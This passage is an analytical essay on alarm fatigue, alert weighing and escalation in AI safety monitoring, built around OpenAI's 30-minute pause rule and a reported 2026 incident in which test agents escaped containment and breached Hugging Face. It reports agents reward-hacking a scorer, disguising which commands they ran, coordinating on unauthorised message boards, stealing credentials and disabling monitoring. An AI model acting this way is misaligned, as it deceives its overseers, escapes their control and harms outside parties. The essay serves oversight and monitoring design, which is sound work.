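*Alarm fatigue* is a decline in people's response to alarms after many false ones. Reviewers may take longer to open such cases, read them less carefully or stop opening them. A reviewer who closed every alert from monitor A unread would be right 98.4% of the time but catch nothing, so the share of correct decisions can't reveal alarm fatigue.

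Complaints and alert counts don't measure this harm either. The survey of security executives that Erbacher quoted shows a heavy workload but not how many attacks staff missed because of it. The industrial studies that Axelsson used come closer to measuring it, because they concern operators' trust in their equipment. The direct measure is how often and how quickly people respond correctly to true alerts as false ones increase.

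A company can measure this by planting harmful cases in the review queue. Suppose reviewers catch 19 of 20 planted cases in a week with 50 alerts, and 14 of 20 in a week with 500. Their hit rate seems to have dropped from 95% to 70%, but a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if the extra alerts had no effect. The company would need to repeat the test, preferably alternating busy and quiet weeks so that the effect of a staff change is not mistaken for fatigue.

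If the effect is real, sending reviewers more cases can reduce the number of harmful ones they find. The 15 best cases contain 4.2 harmful workspaces, and reviewers who catch 95% of them find 4.0. Adding the 248 cases that only A and B flag raises the total to 7, but if the longer queue lowered the share reviewers catch below 57%, they would find fewer than 4.0.

### What an assessment should contain

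A reviewer needs enough information to make a decision and to notice if the calculation has gone wrong. For the workspace with three alerts, an assessment could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The agent is copying data it has no business with |
| Probability and range | 36%, or 5% to 85% if the base rate is wrong by a factor of ten |
| Strongest evidence | Unusual network traffic (C, ratio 25) and suspicious text (A, ratio 16); B adds only 1.4 after A |
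| Best harmless explanation | Training material set off A and B, and C's alert is a coincidence |
| Not monitored | Network logs are missing for two hours; no monitor read the helper agents' transcripts |
| Next check | Search for training material: 99.6% if there is none, 1.7% if there is some |
| Action | Review now, and pause if the search finds none |

The probability, averaged over the company's uncertainty, determines the best action for now. The range shows how much that probability could change with more information. Here the range covers two of the four actions in the earlier table, so the reviewer has good reason to investigate.

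Two or three pieces of evidence are usually enough if each is listed with its weight and a link to the log. A list of 40 alerts would hide that most of them repeat one another. The harmless explanation should be more specific than "possible false positive", so that the reviewer knows what to check. In the earlier example of a burst of alerts, it could be training material or a faulty monitor.

The entry on what was not monitored prevents a reviewer from treating missing data as reassurance.

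### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI described a rule that makes pausing the default (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

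This monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers all tool use by Astra, a more capable model. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. It also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity, so a pause could come up to an hour after the flag.

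In OpenAI's account, people decide whether to pause, although Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic. In its August report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was still building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded to a page.

OpenAI gives no probability for "conclusively", but any reading of the word implies a threshold and a ratio of costs. If teams may let an activity continue only when they are 99% sure that it is harmless, they pause at any probability of harm above 1%. Since the threshold is F / (F + M), M must be 99 times F:

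| Certainty needed to continue | Pause if the probability of harm exceeds | Implied cost of a missed case |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19 needless pauses |
| 99% | 1% | 99 needless pauses |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 999 needless pauses |

This standard is demanding. In the invented company, if a reviewer found training material, the probability of harm would fall to 1.7%. That would be low enough to let the agent continue under the 95% reading but not under the 99% reading.

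A ratio of 99 is plausible if a needless pause is short and affects only one training run. If each pause lasts 12 hours, 99 of them lose about 50 days of one run. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days after another model escaped onto the internet in September. If the pause stopped five similar runs, OpenAI lost 55 days of training, not counting any damage outside the company. Some of the pause might have been necessary anyway, because OpenAI used it to strengthen its security.

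The half-hour wait is harder to reconcile with such a low threshold. Suppose that a flag has a 10% chance of being real, a missed case does 99 times as much harm as a full needless pause, and a short pause during the investigation does a tenth as much harm as a full one. Pausing first then does less expected harm if a harmful agent would do more than about 1% of its damage in that half hour. Waiting makes sense if serious damage usually comes much later or if even a brief interruption is very harmful.

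According to The Tribune, monitors flagged the escape in the September incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But a quick decision helps only if the company can carry it out, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed.

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission before producing more output. If the central system fails, all requests are refused by default, so work stops.

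*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that monitors can now send the stop request themselves, so a pause no longer always has to wait for a person. The article mentions no new deadline for human reviewers, and the 30-minute rule may still apply to alerts that do not trigger an immediate stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without those figures, outsiders cannot estimate how often the policy pauses jobs needlessly.

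## The warning signs before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule after an incident in which its staff saw several warnings but did not connect them. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software and asks it to break in through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could all fetch software packages from a shared server running a program called Artifactory.

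### What staff saw

OpenAI published the sequence of signals in August:

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and disallowed internet access | An internal team | Agents went on using the server in this way |
| 27 June | A port sweep, which checks what services on a network will answer | A security monitoring tool, then responders | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
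| 5 July | An alert after the server failed, then evidence that someone had taken administrator control of it | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual calls to an identity system | The security monitoring tool, then responders | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the breach on 20 July |

Before the breach, staff had three main explanations to consider. The agents might have been cheating on their tasks without being able to leave the test environment, they might have had a route outside, or there might have been an ordinary fault, such as a wrong network setting.

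In May, a fault could explain the internet access, because OpenAI's network rules differed between jobs and some jobs were allowed to browse. Cheating that stayed contained could explain the message board, where the first post asked for a missing file. A route to the outside would directly explain the internet access, and agents could use the board to tell one another about the route.

Contained cheating was a natural explanation for the port sweep on 27 June, since a sweep is less surprising in a hacking test than in most other work. But the responders traced it to agents that were using the server as a message board and to reach other parts of the research network, which an ordinary fault would be unlikely to cause. This didn't prove that the agents could reach the internet, but anyone who remembered the May sighting would have had reason to check.

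The server's failure on 4 July looked at first like an ordinary fault. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account, along with added programs that could run commands, so a fault could not fully explain the failure. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the weak points it had found. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents again reached an outside website through the rebuilt server.

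The breach ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. When the alert of 19 July came, nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face.

Responders connected the agents to the breach through stolen credentials. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach. This match alone left some doubt, because agents had found some credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account, and an unrelated attack would be very unlikely to share all three.

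### What combining the signals could have added

Suppose that before any signal, contained cheating had a probability of 90%, an ordinary fault 9% and a route outside 1%. The table gives invented figures for how probable each signal is under each hypothesis, relative to contained cheating:

| Signal | Contained cheating | Ordinary fault | Route outside | Probability of a route outside from this signal alone |
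|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9.2% |
| 27 June | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.2% |
| 5 July | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.9% |

If the signals were conditionally independent, the three together would give a probability of 82%. They probably weren't, because a busy message board could lead to both a port sweep and an overloaded server even if no agent could get out. If this dependence reduces the June signal's likelihood ratio to 2 given the May signal, and the July signal's to 4 given both, the probability is 47%. With these ratios, an on-call responder on 27 June who knew about the May sighting would have estimated 18%, compared with 4.2% without it.

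The decision to resume on 7 July also depended on the repair. If the rebuild had an 80% chance of closing any route, the probability that one remained was 9.4% on the combined evidence and 2.0% on the evidence of 5 July alone. Combining the signals would therefore change the decision if a breach was between about 10 and 50 times as bad as a needless delay. A break-in at another company could well be more than 50 times as bad as a few days' delay to a test, and in that case the evidence of 5 July alone was reason enough for OpenAI to keep the tests off.

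These results depend heavily on the invented ratios. Halving each ratio for a route outside lowers the 47% to 10%. Anyone choosing these ratios after the breach will also tend to choose high ones.

### Detection, grouping, weighing and escalation

Detection was part of the problem. OpenAI's investigators later found that agents had taken administrator control of the server on 26 June, but responders did not find evidence of this for nine days. OpenAI lists no alerts from the restart on 7 July until 19 July, a period that includes the whole breach. Its language-model monitors, which read agents' reasoning, had focused on coding agents that staff used rather than on research runs.

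The first three signals shared a server, which was an obvious key for grouping them. But one went to an internal team, another to on-call staff and the third to incident responders, and OpenAI describes no case that brought them together. Hugging Face seems to have grouped its own evidence faster. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish news report, quotes the account of Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, who said his security team noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon realized from the parallel activity that this was no ordinary human attacker.

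Hugging Face then had trouble analysing the attack. Commercial language models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*. Hugging Face had to run an open model on its own computers to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. A company that plans to summarise alerts with a language model should test beforehand whether the model will analyse evidence of an attack.

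The decision of 27 June looks more like a failure to weigh the evidence properly, since the responders had already connected the sweep to the message board. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The responders may have thought that cheating explained the alert, and the agents were cheating. But knowing why agents misbehave doesn't show that they are contained, and these agents were still cheating when they broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

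Escalation also failed. The responders in June knew about the message board, but on 5 July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI now plans fixed triggers for escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and clearer rules about who may approve a restart. With such triggers, the sightings in May and June should both have reached senior staff, even if the people who first saw them thought they were minor.

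### What METR found

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later. Their findings are therefore of little help in judging how staff should have read the signals in May and June. The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded.

The investigation shows how much a monitor would miss by judging one run at a time. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in quickly. Hundreds of alerts about these agents would have had one common cause, so looking at the server itself would have been more informative. METR estimates that over 90% of the entries in the relevant part of the server, excluding messages,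 related to cheating on cyber tasks, and less than 5% looked like ordinary use. The estimate is based on a copy of the server's contents that OpenAI made on 20 July, so the proportions may have been different in June.

About 7% of the transcripts METR examined were also misleading, because an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But they made little effort to disguise their reasoning, and many stated their plans openly in it. In this incident, a monitor that read both reasoning and commands would therefore have had an advantage over one that read only commands.

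The evidence was hard to interpret even after the breach. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. One automated analyst missed a large amount of data, and another described an agent's malicious change to a private code repository without making clear that it was deceptive. An on-call responder in June had far less time and did not know what to look for.

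### How many similar signals were harmless

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than that admission. An earlier response might also have failed, since agents got out again within three days of the 5 July response.

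The signals in May and June stand out because investigators started with the breach and worked backwards. Their value as warnings depends on how many similar signals were not followed by a breach. If one in 40 such signals preceded a breach, stopping the test after every signal would be worthwhile only if a breach was more than 39 times as bad as a needless stop. At one in 1,000, a breach would have to be more than 999 times as bad.

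OpenAI's report does not include such a count, but it suggests that many similar signals were harmless. In training and testing, the great majority of cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. In one training run that helped produce the main model behind the breach, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Someone would have had to read the messages to notice that change, because counting them would not have revealed it.

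Later disclosures suggest that routes to outside systems were more common than staff may have assumed. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites during training in June. Those intrusions count as missed warnings only if someone at OpenAI knew about them before the July breach.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases, which are not confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes a CNBC report in which Bonta says OpenAI withheld the details his office needed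 to evaluate the incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The figure of 80 can't fill the gap, because it counts losses of control and leaves out alerts that proved harmless. It also doesn't show how many of those incidents were preceded by warnings. OpenAI could run a fairer check by collecting every comparable signal in its records from May and June, removing anything learned later, and asking reviewers who don't know the outcomes which tests they would have stopped.

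Risk also seems to vary by task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If this pattern holds in other tests, alerts from runs on apparently impossible tasks should start with higher prior odds.

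### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The timing is plausible because agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers. An alert within about the first two days of that period would have been early enough.

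OpenAI doesn't explain how it reached this conclusion or give a false-alarm rate. It reports that, in a related experiment, a different system that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But those runs all came from the incident, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms. OpenAI also says that hindsight has made its retrospective searches better at finding this kind of behaviour. The current monitors may have benefited from the same lessons, in which case this incident is not a fair test of them.

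A weak monitor could have caught this incident. More than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. A monitor that flagged only 5% of such runs would have a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50, if its misses were independent. It is harder to avoid paging staff about harmless runs. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. With 30,000 harmless runs and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, staff would get about 30 needless pages. They might well dismiss the real one as more cheating. The 30-minute rule is meant to prevent this.

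METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The September escape, which monitors flagged quickly, is better evidence that the new system works, because it happened after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring. But one success is not evidence of how often the system raises false alarms.

The claim also assumes that the monitoring would have stayed on. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do that, a replay of old transcripts overstates what the monitors would have caught, because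 agents can't interfere with the monitors during a replay.
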